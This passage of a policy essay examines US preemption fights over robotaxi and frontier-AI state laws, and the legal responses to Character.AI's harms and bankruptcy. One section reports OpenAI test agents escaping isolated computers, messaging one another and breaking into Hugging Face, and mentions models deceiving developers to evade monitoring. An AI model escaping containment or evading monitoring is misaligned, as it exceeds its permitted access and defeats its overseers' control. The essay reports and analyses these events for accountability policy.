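The evidence that the cars cause fewer injuries is therefore fairly strong, but the evidence on deaths is much weaker. About 1.2 people die in traffic per 100 million miles driven in the United States, so 270 million miles of average driving would produce only about three deaths, too few for a firm comparison. The evidence on freeway driving is also limited, because Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public only in November 2025.

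A good average safety record is also consistent with the DMV's ban, because a fleet can injure fewer people overall and still have a fault that could kill a road worker.

### Bills to displace state rules

In February 2026 a House subcommittee voted 12–11 to advance the SELF DRIVE Act. The bill would set federal safety standards, preempt state laws on automated vehicles and allow cars without steering wheels, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). An industry group that represents Waymo supported the bill, and unions opposed it. According to Smart Cities Dive (2026), Representative Debbie Dingell, a Democrat who had co-sponsored the bill, withdrew her support and voted no, but still expected Congress to agree on a bipartisan law.

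Supporters of the SELF DRIVE Act make the same argument that Congress hears about state laws on AI models. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter for the Record on SELF DRIVE Act* (2026) says that the proposal would prevent a "patchwork" of state rules by clarifying which level of government is responsible for what. It would also require the Department of Transportation to finish rules on the design and safety of automated vehicles. If the cars do prevent most injury crashes, every state that delays them with a badly designed permit system is allowing avoidable injuries and some deaths.

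Brooks (2026), testifying for the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, objected that the draft bill removed state and local accountability without enough federal oversight to replace it. Under the bill, companies could have deployed cars commercially without public notice or a federal safety evaluation, and would have had to report less about crashes than NHTSA already required.

The November ban is awkward for the bill's supporters, because a federal ceiling that took away California's power over permits would have left the closed-lane problem to NHTSA, where the recall began without a remedy. The bill's effect would depend on its final wording, since Congress could preempt state design standards and still let a state remove a dangerous car from its roads. The argument against a patchwork of state rules is also weaker for robotaxis than for most products, because each ride is local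 and Waymo already operates in 15 metropolitan areas under several states' rules.

The case for a uniform rule is stronger for trucks that cross state lines, because a driverless truck cannot easily pick up a human driver at the border of a state that requires one. The office of Rep. Fong, a California Republican, counts 35 states that allow some form of driverless truck testing or deployment. His provisions in another bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, would override state laws that require a human driver in highly automated trucks. California barred driverless vehicles over 10,000 pounds until April 2026, and its new rules still require 500,000 miles of testing with a safety driver before a heavy truck can run without one.

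A House committee advanced the truck bill in May. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) called this significant bipartisan progress, but in June the firm was unsure whether the House would agree on wider legislation for automated vehicles or whether the Senate would take up the subject before the term ended.

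## Who may write the rules for AI developers

Congress has regulated car safety since 1966, so the bills on driverless cars would extend an existing federal system. No such system exists for the companies that build the most powerful AI models. States wrote the first binding safety rules for these companies. The White House and some members of Congress have tried to displace those rules, but Congress has not passed a law to do so.

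### Three laws from one template

California's first attempt, SB 1047, was vetoed in 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that later state bills put more weight on transparency and less on liability, partly because of the controversy over SB 1047. One of these was California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026 (Center Forward, 2026). New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use nearly the same text and take effect on 1 January 2027, although Illinois gives large developers another year to meet the main duties.

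All three laws apply to developers of "frontier models", which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. The laws focus on "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack unsupervised, or escaping its developer's control.

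For one large developer, the three laws compare as follows:

| Duty | California | New York | Illinois | Effect of having all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Publish a safety framework** | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | Duplicates |
| **Publish a report when releasing a new model** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Duplicates |
| **Report a critical safety incident** | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | The shortest deadline governs |
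| **File ownership details with the state** | No | Yes | Yes | Duplicates |
| **Pay for a yearly independent audit** | No | No | From January 2028 | Adds a duty |
| **Protect whistleblowers** | Yes | No | Yes, with monthly updates to the employee | Adds a duty |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Adds up |

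Suppose the company discovers an incident on a Monday and nobody's life is in immediate danger. New York and Illinois require a report by Thursday, while California's deadline is Tuesday of the week after next. The company can meet all three deadlines by reporting to every state by Thursday. No state's rules in the table forbid what another state requires.

Each state law also lets a developer comply by meeting a federal standard that the state has designated as substantially equivalent, although Illinois accepts one only if it requires audits at least as rigorous as its own. OpenAI has endorsed the shared template as the basis for a national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. The American Enterprise Institute usually favours light regulation, but its *Regulating the Frontier*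 (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point.

The next state might not copy the template. If a state required its own approval before a model's release, developers would face something like Buchanan and Yoon's second parking permit. But the current laws require no such approval, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes bills in other states, including Michigan and Massachusetts, as part of the same trend towards published safety frameworks.

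California and Illinois evidently see the appeal of uniformity, since both bar their own cities from writing rules for frontier models.

### Laws on discrimination and chatbots

The same developer may also have to follow state laws that have little to do with catastrophes. These include:

| Law | What it requires | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| **Texas's TRAIGA, in force since January 2026** | Not building or offering AI intended to encourage self-harm or crime, or to discriminate unlawfully | The state attorney general, after giving the company 60 days to fix the problem |
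| **Colorado's SB 24-205, as passed in 2024** | Reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI used in major decisions, such as hiring and lending | The state attorney general |
| **California's 2025 law on companion chatbots** | A plan for responding to suicidal users; a reminder to minors every three hours that the chatbot isn't human | Injured users |
| **New York's 2025 law on companion chatbots** | A plan for responding to suicidal users; a similar reminder to all users every three hours | The state attorney general |

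These laws mostly add requirements without contradicting one another. A chatbot company could satisfy both of the last two by sending every American user a reminder every three hours. Texas forbids only intentional discrimination, while Colorado's act also covers unintentional discrimination, so a company that meets Colorado's standard will usually meet Texas's too.

Duplicated filings are unlikely to trouble a developer with revenue above $500 million, because most of the work is testing the model and writing the framework, which the developer does once. Illinois's audit is probably the largest extra expense. The patchwork argument is more persuasive for small companies, which can fall under the Texas, Colorado and chatbot laws without a large legal department. Showing over-regulation, though, would require knowing what compliance costs and how much harm it prevents.

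### What a president can do without Congress

Congress came closest to stopping the states in 2025, when a budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state laws that restrict AI. Supporters offered to shorten it to five years. In July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). By November, Republicans were seeking similar language (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*).

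President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that December. The order created a Justice Department task force to sue states, directed the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House released a framework for legislation, which had no force unless Congress enacted it.

The order could not preempt any state law by itself, because the Supremacy Clause covers the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties, but not executive orders. The order mainly tells federal officials how to use powers they already have. A federal agency's regulations can displace state law only if Congress gave the agency that power. This is why the CFTC's case against state gambling laws depends on the word "swap" in a statute. Congress has given no agency general authority over how companies develop AI, so the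 task force needs another legal ground for each lawsuit.

xAI, which develops the Grok chatbot, sued over Colorado's algorithmic discrimination law, SB 24-205, on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department moved to join the case two weeks later, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) notes that this was the only state law the executive order had named. The Justice Department argued that the act violates the Equal Protection Clause by making companies prevent unintentional differences in how their products affect people of different races and sexes, and by exempting some discrimination that is meant to increase diversity.

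If the department is right, Colorado's act comes closer than any other law in the tables to a true conflict, because a company might have to treat people differently by race to equalise results. Colorado could reply that a company can often comply in other ways, such as removing a factor that predicts race but not job performance.

Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* reports that xAI soon agreed to wait for the state to finish its rules before asking for an injunction, and that Colorado would not enforce the act against xAI until the court ruled on that request. This gave xAI, but no other company, temporary relief without a ruling on the constitutional question.

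### How pressure changed state bills

The administration had more success with bills that had not yet passed. In March 2026, Ken Yager, a Republican state senator in Tennessee, presented a bill to regulate frontier models and companion chatbots. Two weeks later, after the White House intervened, he supported an amendment that removed the frontier model provisions. The chatbot provisions could go ahead because the executive order exempts child safety. MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws* describes this case and reports that frontier bills in Nebraska, Florida and Utah also stalled or changed after federal pressure.

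In Missouri, a broad bill on AI liability met objections that it could cost the state $900 million in federal broadband funding. The federal government can attach conditions to grants only if Congress has authorised them, so Missouri might have won in court if it had passed the bill and lost the money. But legislators had to consider that a case could take years while rural constituents waited for broadband, and that the bill's benefits were uncertain. A threat to withhold funding can therefore deter a state from passing a law even if courts would find the withholding unlawful.

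This kind of pressure works best on states whose leaders belong to the president's party or badly need the money. Illinois passed SB 315 several months after the order.

Tennessee appears to have a regulatory gap, because the state dropped its rules on frontier models and no federal rule replaced them. The closest federal equivalent is another executive order, from June 2026, which invites developers to voluntarily share new models with the government for security testing before release.

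The gap in prevention is smaller than it looks, because developers generally release the same model nationwide, and a safety framework written for California therefore gives people in Tennessee some protection too. But incident reports go to California's officials, not Tennessee's, and only California's attorney general can seek penalties if a developer ignores its framework.

California's SB 53 does less for people in Missouri, because Missouri's bill concerned liability and SB 53 does not compensate people injured by a model. Injured Missourians would have to rely on ordinary negligence or product liability law, which might be enough for some. Calling this under-regulation would be premature until a recognised harm goes without a remedy.

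### Where development ends and use begins

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a draft Great American AI Act, which would have created federal safety duties for frontier developers in exchange for a three-year bar on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. States could still have regulated how people offer and use AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes Trahan's office as saying that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". The draft did not distinguish federalizing these laws from preempting them. The bill would also have displaced a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data.

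The division resembles the old one between the car and the driver, and it has a similar weakness. Imagine that a small company offers teenagers a companion chatbot built on a large developer's model. In tests, the chatbot sometimes encourages self-harm. A state could respond in several ways:

| What the state requires | Development or use? | Could the state require it under the June draft? |
|---|---|---|
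| The small company must warn users and end dangerous conversations | Use | Yes |
| The small company must not offer a chatbot that encourages self-harm | Use, although compliance may require a different model | Probably |
| The small company must pass a safety test before launch | Could be either | Uncertain |
| The large developer must train the model to refuse such requests | Development | Probably not |

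Suppose the small company adds a filter that catches nine out of ten dangerous replies. The tenth comes from how the large developer trained the model, which the small company can't change. The state can ban the chatbot but can't order the large developer to fix the model. If the ban covers every app built on the same model, the developer will lose all those customers in the state unless it retrains the model. The ban would then influence development even though it regulates only use.

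A court might accept this, because the law never mentions training, or it might decide that the state was regulating development indirectly. Developers and legislators would have to wait for the ruling, as Kalshi and the states are waiting to learn what counts as a swap. The Future of Privacy Forum expected the June draft to cause similar uncertainty for chatbot laws that require changes to how a company trains or tests a model before release.

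The draft's safety rules were stricter than state law in some ways and weaker in others. Large developers would have needed an outside assessment every six months from a federally licensed organisation, while Illinois will require a yearly audit and the other two states require none. But developers would have had 15 days to report most incidents, compared with three days in New York and Illinois. The draft also left out incidents in which a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring, which the state laws cover.

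Groups representing industry, labour and civil society all opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework for frontier AI, but argued that Congress should not pass it without narrowing the preemption and strengthening the federal powers.

### A narrower bill

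Obernolte and Trahan followed up in July with the FRONTIER Act, which largely avoids relying on the distinction between development and use. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), it would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in three areas related to catastrophic risk: transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would preserve laws that protect minors, so the state in the chatbot example would have a much better chance of keeping its rules. The bill also restores deception by a model to the list of reportable incidents.

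The summary is less clear about existing laws. It says the bar applies to "new" obligations, but also that the clause is aimed at statutes like the three already enacted.

The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, a power that none of the three state laws provides. A first order could last 45 days and a final order 90 days. The Secretary could renew a final order after making a new finding. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on those grounds.

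States would lose much of their power to write rules and could not tighten the federal standards, but they could still enforce them. A state attorney general who opted in could receive reports and sue a developer for up to $1 million per violation per day. If the U.S. Attorney General then sued over the same violations, the state's case would pause. This arrangement is sensible because it lets a state act when federal officials don't and prevents two governments from pursuing the same penalty at once.

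Several details of the FRONTIER Act could leave gaps, including which companies it covers. California would require a company with $600 million in annual revenue that had spent $700 million on AI development over three years to publish a safety framework. The FRONTIER Act would not, because it covers only companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years.

The computing threshold could cause a similar problem later. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the official in charge could raise the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but not lower it. Critics of California's SB 1047 warned that a threshold based on computing power might miss smaller models that more efficient training had made dangerous. If that happened under the FRONTIER Act, Congress would have to amend the law, and until it did, developers might argue that the bar on state duties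 still applied.

The bill would give developers a year after enactment to publish their first frameworks. If its bar on state duties displaced existing laws immediately, California's requirement would end before the federal one began.

The summary of the July bill does not mention tribes. The bill would bar rules made by "any State or political subdivision". A tribe is neither, so courts would face the familiar question of whether a clause that names only states also displaces tribal law. The bill would also give state attorneys general, but not tribal governments, the right to receive reports and to sue.

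### The case for one rulebook

The patchwork of state laws is one of the weaker arguments for a federal law, because the existing frontier laws barely conflict. Supporters of preemption usually start with it anyway. The Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight*, for example, promises developers "a single, clear national standard".

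A better argument for leaving the rules to Congress, the only legislature the whole country elects, is that a company trains a model once and then releases it everywhere. If California dictates how the company trains it, people in Tennessee get a model shaped by legislators they can't vote for. Albuquerque made the same complaint about water standards set by Isleta, a pueblo downstream, and the reply was that people downstream also had to live with the city's choices. That reply is weaker for AI, because California is protecting its residents from a product they share with the whole country, and every other state has as much reason to set the rules.

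The national security argument for federal regulation is also fairly strong. To judge whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, a regulator may need classified information and scarce specialists, which fifty states can't each have. Sending details of the same security flaw to several agencies also gives attackers more places to steal them from. These points support a strong federal regulator, but they don't show that Congress must stop states from adding a whistleblower rule or an audit requirement.

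### The case for the states

The best argument for state laws is that they already exist. California's has applied since January 2026, while Congress was still discussing outlines of a federal law in November. For now, displacing state law would mean giving up an enforceable rule when the federal alternative is only a proposal.

States have also tested ideas that Congress later borrowed. The June draft closely followed the three state laws on safety frameworks and incident reports. Campaigners failed to get independent audits into the California and New York laws, but Illinois later accepted them. The success of this experimentation is modest, because Illinois's audits don't start until 2028 and nobody yet knows whether they will find problems. If they don't, a three-year bar on new state rules would make it harder to try something else.

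Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that state lawmakers had served as a "backstop" while Congress stalled on regulating technology. The National Indian Gaming Commission has no chair, which has stopped all federal punishment of tribal casinos that break the rules and shows how useful a backstop can be. The FRONTIER Act would give most regulatory powers to a single Under Secretary of Commerce. If that post fell vacant, state attorneys general could still sue under the bill, but they could not write a rule that the Under Secretary had failed to write.

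Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI proposed a test for any compromise: a national standard should "protect at least as much as it preempts". The 2025 moratorium failed this test because it offered no safety rules in exchange for preemption. The June draft did better on audits and worse on reporting deadlines.

### What the midterms change

On 19 November 2026, Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, outlined the SAFE AI Act, which would set minimum federal standards and let states adopt stronger protections. The act would require safety frameworks and incident reports from frontier developers and allow emergency orders to stop dangerous models. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) quotes Maloy as wanting to leave room for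 "Utah and other states" to set their own safeguards, but does not mention tribes.

Under a federal floor, a developer would still have to follow Illinois's audit rule, and states with no frontier law, such as Tennessee, would get a minimum level of protection. This would close most of the gap that federal pressure left, but it would not give companies the single rulebook they want.

Trahan released an updated summary of the FRONTIER Act on the same day and said the full text would follow, according to Targeted News Service. The July version went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending there. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current session ends in early January, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

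Democrats will then control both chambers. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork to continue but thinks the election could bring a federal standard. The change of control makes another broad moratorium unlikely, but preemption remains possible because Trahan and some other Democrats have supported a version of it. A bill like the SAFE AI Act would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto. New York's and Illinois's laws take effect on 1 January, before the new Congress meets.

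## Who acts after an AI system does harm

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires no official to investigate when a model does harm. In the two incidents below, one at a chatbot company and one at OpenAI, the people and agencies that responded relied mainly on older laws about defective products, misleading claims and bankruptcy.

### Deaths, lawsuits and a bankruptcy

Character.AI, which former Google researchers founded in 2021, lets people create chatbots with distinct personalities for others to talk to. In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after months of conversations with one of these chatbots. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company. Other families then sued too, including the family of a 13-year-old girl in Colorado who had died in November 2023.

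| Date | Who acted | Power used |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google | Product liability, negligence and wrongful death law |
| December 2024 | Texas opened an investigation | State law on children's privacy |
| September 2025 | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Character.AI and six other companies to answer questions about companion chatbots | Power to study an industry |
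| January 2026 | Kentucky sued | State consumer and privacy law |
| October and November 2026 | State attorneys general intervened in the bankruptcy | Right to be heard on a sale |

In late 2025, nearly two years after Setzer's death, Character.AI stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its chatbots. No court or regulator had ordered it to, but the lawsuits and investigations probably explain the decision. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families.

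The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October. Two days later, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), a coalition of attorneys general told the court that any sale had to address "outstanding regulatory, safety, and privacy issues". The company still planned to auction its platform along with the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors.

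In late November, attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia asked the court to reject Character.AI's plan to sell user data. *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella) quotes Maryland's attorney general as saying that children had trusted the chatbots with their "innermost thoughts and deepest fears". *Character.AI Chat Sale* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the data also included risk scores the company had given to users it flagged. The company's privacy policy had promised not to sell personal information. *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only bidder the company had disclosed was a business set up a day before Character.AI picked it.

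The privacy policy mattered because bankruptcy law restricts sales that would break it. The court must first appoint an ombudsman to advise it on privacy, and can't approve the sale if someone shows that the sale would violate another law. A bankruptcy judge, whose usual concern is paying creditors, therefore had the most direct say over what happened to children's chats.

In early December the company announced in a press release, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), that a buyer had won with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval. According to the release, the buyer will receive users' data, except for the accounts and data of under-18s. If the final sale keeps to those terms, it could meet part of the states' objection, although children who gave a false age when they signed up may still be treated as adults.

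### Who answers after the sale

A bankruptcy filing pauses most private lawsuits against a company. A state can usually continue a suit to enforce its consumer or safety laws, but it can collect a money judgment only through the bankruptcy process.

The buyer normally takes the business free of the seller's debts. A family with a claim over an earlier injury must then share what is left of the sale price with other creditors. If $20 million remains after the lenders and lawyers have been paid, and the unpaid claims total $100 million, each creditor receives 20% of its claim, so a family with a $5 million claim gets $1 million. The family can recover more only from insurance or from another defendant, such as Google. By contrast, Cruise's parent company, General Motors, could afford to pay the woman dragged by a Cruise robotaxi.

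People who don't yet know they have a claim against a bankrupt company may miss the deadline for filing it. There is some precedent for protecting them. In 2016 a federal appeals court let some car owners sue the new General Motors over ignition switches made before the old company's 2009 bankruptcy, because the old company had known of the defect and had not properly notified them.

The buyer of Character.AI will be responsible for what the chatbots do under its ownership. Kentucky could sue the buyer over new violations, but a promise by the old company to change its practices would not automatically bind the buyer. This is why the attorneys general wanted safety terms written into the sale.

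### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had reduced their safeguards and was running them as agents, which carry out tasks with little human direction, on computers that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. The agents reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. About 700 took part. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Hugging Face found that they had accessed five customer datasets.

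Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives a fairly frank account of what went wrong. In late May, an internal team noticed agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission. In early July, the security team dealt with a related outage, but its leaders did not know how significant the agents' communication was, and the tests resumed. OpenAI also had a system for monitoring its models' reasoning but was not running it on these tests. The company estimates that the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI has since required such monitoring for its most capable models and paused some training.

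OpenAI also invited in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, another research group. Three researchers spent six days at the company and had access to over a thousand records of what individual agents did and thought. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. METR took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models.

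But OpenAI chose the period the researchers could examine, which began a month after the first warnings. It could remove any non-public information from their report, apart from the general terms of the arrangement. The researchers agreed not to assess how OpenAI had investigated the incident or planned to fix the problems. Their report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did but little evidence of whether the company had been careless.

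Government agencies began to demand answers later:

| Date in 2026 | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| September | Senator Josh Hawley | Sent OpenAI 16 questions before a planned Senate investigation |
| 30 September | California's attorney general | Served OpenAI with a subpoena |
| 14 October | FTC | Sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic |
| 16 November | California's attorney general | Sued OpenAI |

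The FTC's demands were each more than 50 pages long and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to Axios reporting summarised in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). The agency also planned to make executives testify.

California's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices and endangered the public by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes a company spokesperson as saying that the suit appears to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

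The complaint, as Xinhua summarises it, alleges that investigators learned from the company of over 80 occasions when agents under test had escaped its control, and that the public had heard about only 27 of them. If that is right, the voluntary disclosures left out most of the incidents, and compulsory powers can give investigators a fuller count.

### Nobody had to investigate

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, did not require OpenAI to report the break-in. The law covers a developer's loss of control of a model if it causes death or bodily injury, as Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains, and the break-in caused neither. It also covers some deceptive behaviour by models, but not during an evaluation. An official from the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, told legislators in August that the incident "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local.

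According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, the same office does receive regular summaries of large developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. These summaries could give it some warning, but a developer's risk assessment is a poor substitute for a report of an actual incident.

The FTC, the state attorneys general and Congress could each choose whether to investigate. Public Citizen's *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026) urged Congress to open an investigation, which suggests that the campaigners expected little to happen automatically.

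When an airliner crashes in the United States, by contrast, the airline must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency, and preserve the wreckage. The board must investigate and determine the probable cause.

| | Airliner crash | Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|
| **Who must report it** | The airline | Nobody, under California's frontier law |
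| **Who must investigate** | The safety board | Nobody |
| **Who decides what to examine** | The safety board | OpenAI, for METR's investigation; each agency, for its own |
| **Who controls the published report** | The safety board | METR, subject to OpenAI's redactions |

Airlines and manufacturers contribute their expertise to the board's investigations but don't write its conclusions. The board can't fine anyone or change a safety rule, so it has no regulatory decisions to defend. A company can be candid with somewhat less risk because people suing for damages can't use the board's report as evidence, though they can still use many of the underlying facts.

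An equivalent board for AI might not have had a duty to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. An aircraft "accident" involves death, serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft. The break-in was arguably closer to a serious incident, such as a fire in flight that the crew puts out. Airlines must report those too, but the aviation board can choose whether to investigate them. An AI board would at least have heard about the break-in, and everyone would have known that the board was responsible for deciding whether to investigate.

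An AI investigation would also need different evidence. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Developers guard much of this as a trade secret, so most are unlikely to give investigators full access unless a law requires it.

METR's report also suggests why voluntary access is fragile. Its researchers wrote that they knew their investigation might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this concern affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stood by their conclusions, but a safety board with a legal right of entry would not depend on developers inviting it back.

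### What the general laws can reach

| Law | Who uses it | What it cannot easily reach |
|---|---|---|
| **Federal law on unfair and deceptive practices** | FTC | Dangerous testing that neither harms nor misleads consumers |
| **Product liability** | Injured people and their families | Dangerous conduct that has not yet injured anyone |
| **State consumer and nuisance law** | Mostly state attorneys general | Conduct with no real connection to the state |
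| **Criminal law** | Prosecutors | Most harm that nobody intended |

The FTC can act against deceptive or unfair practices. A practice is deceptive if it misleads consumers about something important to them, and unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. Deception may be the easier case to make because the direct victim in July was another technology company, and the FTC's request for marketing materials fits that approach. But the agency has fewer claims to challenge when a company makes few promises about safety, and it usually can't fine a company for a first violation.

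Product liability suits can compensate people, which the FTC often can't do. *Carrier v. OpenAI* (2026), a wrongful death suit over ChatGPT, alleges both a defective design and a failure to warn. Whether a chatbot is a "product" has been disputed. In May 2025 the federal judge in Garcia's case let her claims proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas its chatbots expressed. Families must also prove that the design caused the death, which is hard when a suicide may have had several causes. Product liability doesn't fit the Hugging Face break-in well, because the model mainly responsible was never on sale.

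State consumer law is broader. On 1 June, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and at least eight states had sued the company before California did, mostly over harm to ChatGPT's users. PPC Land (2026) reports that Florida is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, and that the state's complaint also names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant.

California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If it counted each person the company misled, and that included a million Californians, the maximum would be $5 billion. Judges have considerable discretion over how to count violations, so the penalty is hard to predict.

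California also argues that OpenAI is a public nuisance, meaning that it interferes with rights the whole community shares. If a court agrees, it could order the company to change how it tests its models, even though the agents' attack caused little known harm to Californians. But courts differ on how far nuisance law extends. In 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a $465 million judgement against Johnson & Johnson over opioids because it thought the state had stretched nuisance law too far.

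Criminal law is the least likely to apply. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* quotes Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, who said that the same intrusion by a foreign state would probably be a crime. But federal computer crime law generally requires intent. OpenAI told its models to hack within a test, not to attack another company, and a model can't be a defendant. Prosecutors find it easier to punish a cover-up, as they did when Cruise gave a federal regulator a false report, but a company with no duty to report can often stay silent.

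### A complaint that nobody has to resolve

Character.AI ran its own chatbots and OpenAI ran its own tests, so it was clear which company to blame. Responsibility is harder to assign when one company develops a model and another deploys it.

Imagine that a man in Ohio uses a health-coaching app from a small company, which built it on a large developer's model. The app tells him that he can stop taking his blood thinner, and he has a stroke. He might get these answers:

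| Where he complains | Likely answer |
|---|---|
| The app company | The mistake came from the model |
| The developer | Its terms forbid unsupervised medical advice, and the app company removed a warning |
| The Food and Drug Administration | It does not regulate most general wellness apps |
| The state medical board | It licenses people, not software |
| The FTC | It records complaints but doesn't resolve individual ones |
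| The state attorney general | The office may contact the app company but can't represent him |

Each answer might be accurate, but the man would still have no remedy. The Food and Drug Administration might decide that an app giving advice about prescription drugs is a medical device after all, but he would still have to sue to get his hospital bills paid.

A court might treat the model as a component, like the brakes in a car. The maker of a component is generally liable if the component was defective, or if the maker helped build it into a product and this made the product defective. The man's lawyer would therefore want to know how often the model gave this kind of advice without the app company's instructions, and whether the developer had helped design the app. The developer has the test results and the app company has the instructions, but the man probably can't make either company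 hand them over without a lawsuit.

Suppose a jury awards the plaintiff $1 million and finds the app company 70% responsible and the developer 30%. If the app company is bankrupt, the plaintiff gets $300,000 in states where each defendant pays only its own share, but can collect the full $1 million from the developer in states where either defendant can be made to pay the whole amount.

Developers object that this second rule makes them pay for the carelessness of every business that uses their models. They have a point, because a developer often can't see what an app company has told its customers. But if only the app company is liable, a developer has less reason to fix a fault that affects thousands of apps, and many app companies are too small to pay for a serious injury. Dividing responsibility by what each company controls seems fairest. The developer would answer for how it trained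 and tested the model, and the app company for its instructions, warnings and choice of customers. Even this division would leave some hard cases, such as the dispute over the removed warning.

### Are many enforcers better than one?

The Hugging Face case supports the view that having several enforcers is a strength. The California office that receives incident reports concluded that this one was outside its remit, but the state's attorney general sued under a different law. Republican attorneys general from 15 states also pressed OpenAI to stop the tests until it could show they were safe, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. A company would struggle to persuade officials from both parties and so many governments not to act.

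Having more regulators involved doesn't guarantee good information. Pennsylvania's announcement says that OpenAI "released" the experimental model, but the company was testing it internally. Until California and the FTC issued subpoenas, outsiders depended largely on what OpenAI and Hugging Face chose to disclose, much as Cruise's regulators depended on Cruise's own video.

Duplicate inquiries add work, but probably not much for a company of OpenAI's size. California, the FTC and Senator Hawley all asked the company about the same incident within a few weeks, and it could use many of the same documents to answer all three. A small app company might struggle to meet the same demands.

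Private lawsuits are easier to combine than suits by different states. In *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a California court agreed to coordinate several suits against OpenAI, although two of the plaintiffs objected. No court can combine suits that different states bring in their own courts, but the states' attorneys general can choose to work together. In the Character.AI bankruptcy, 42 of them filed a single objection.

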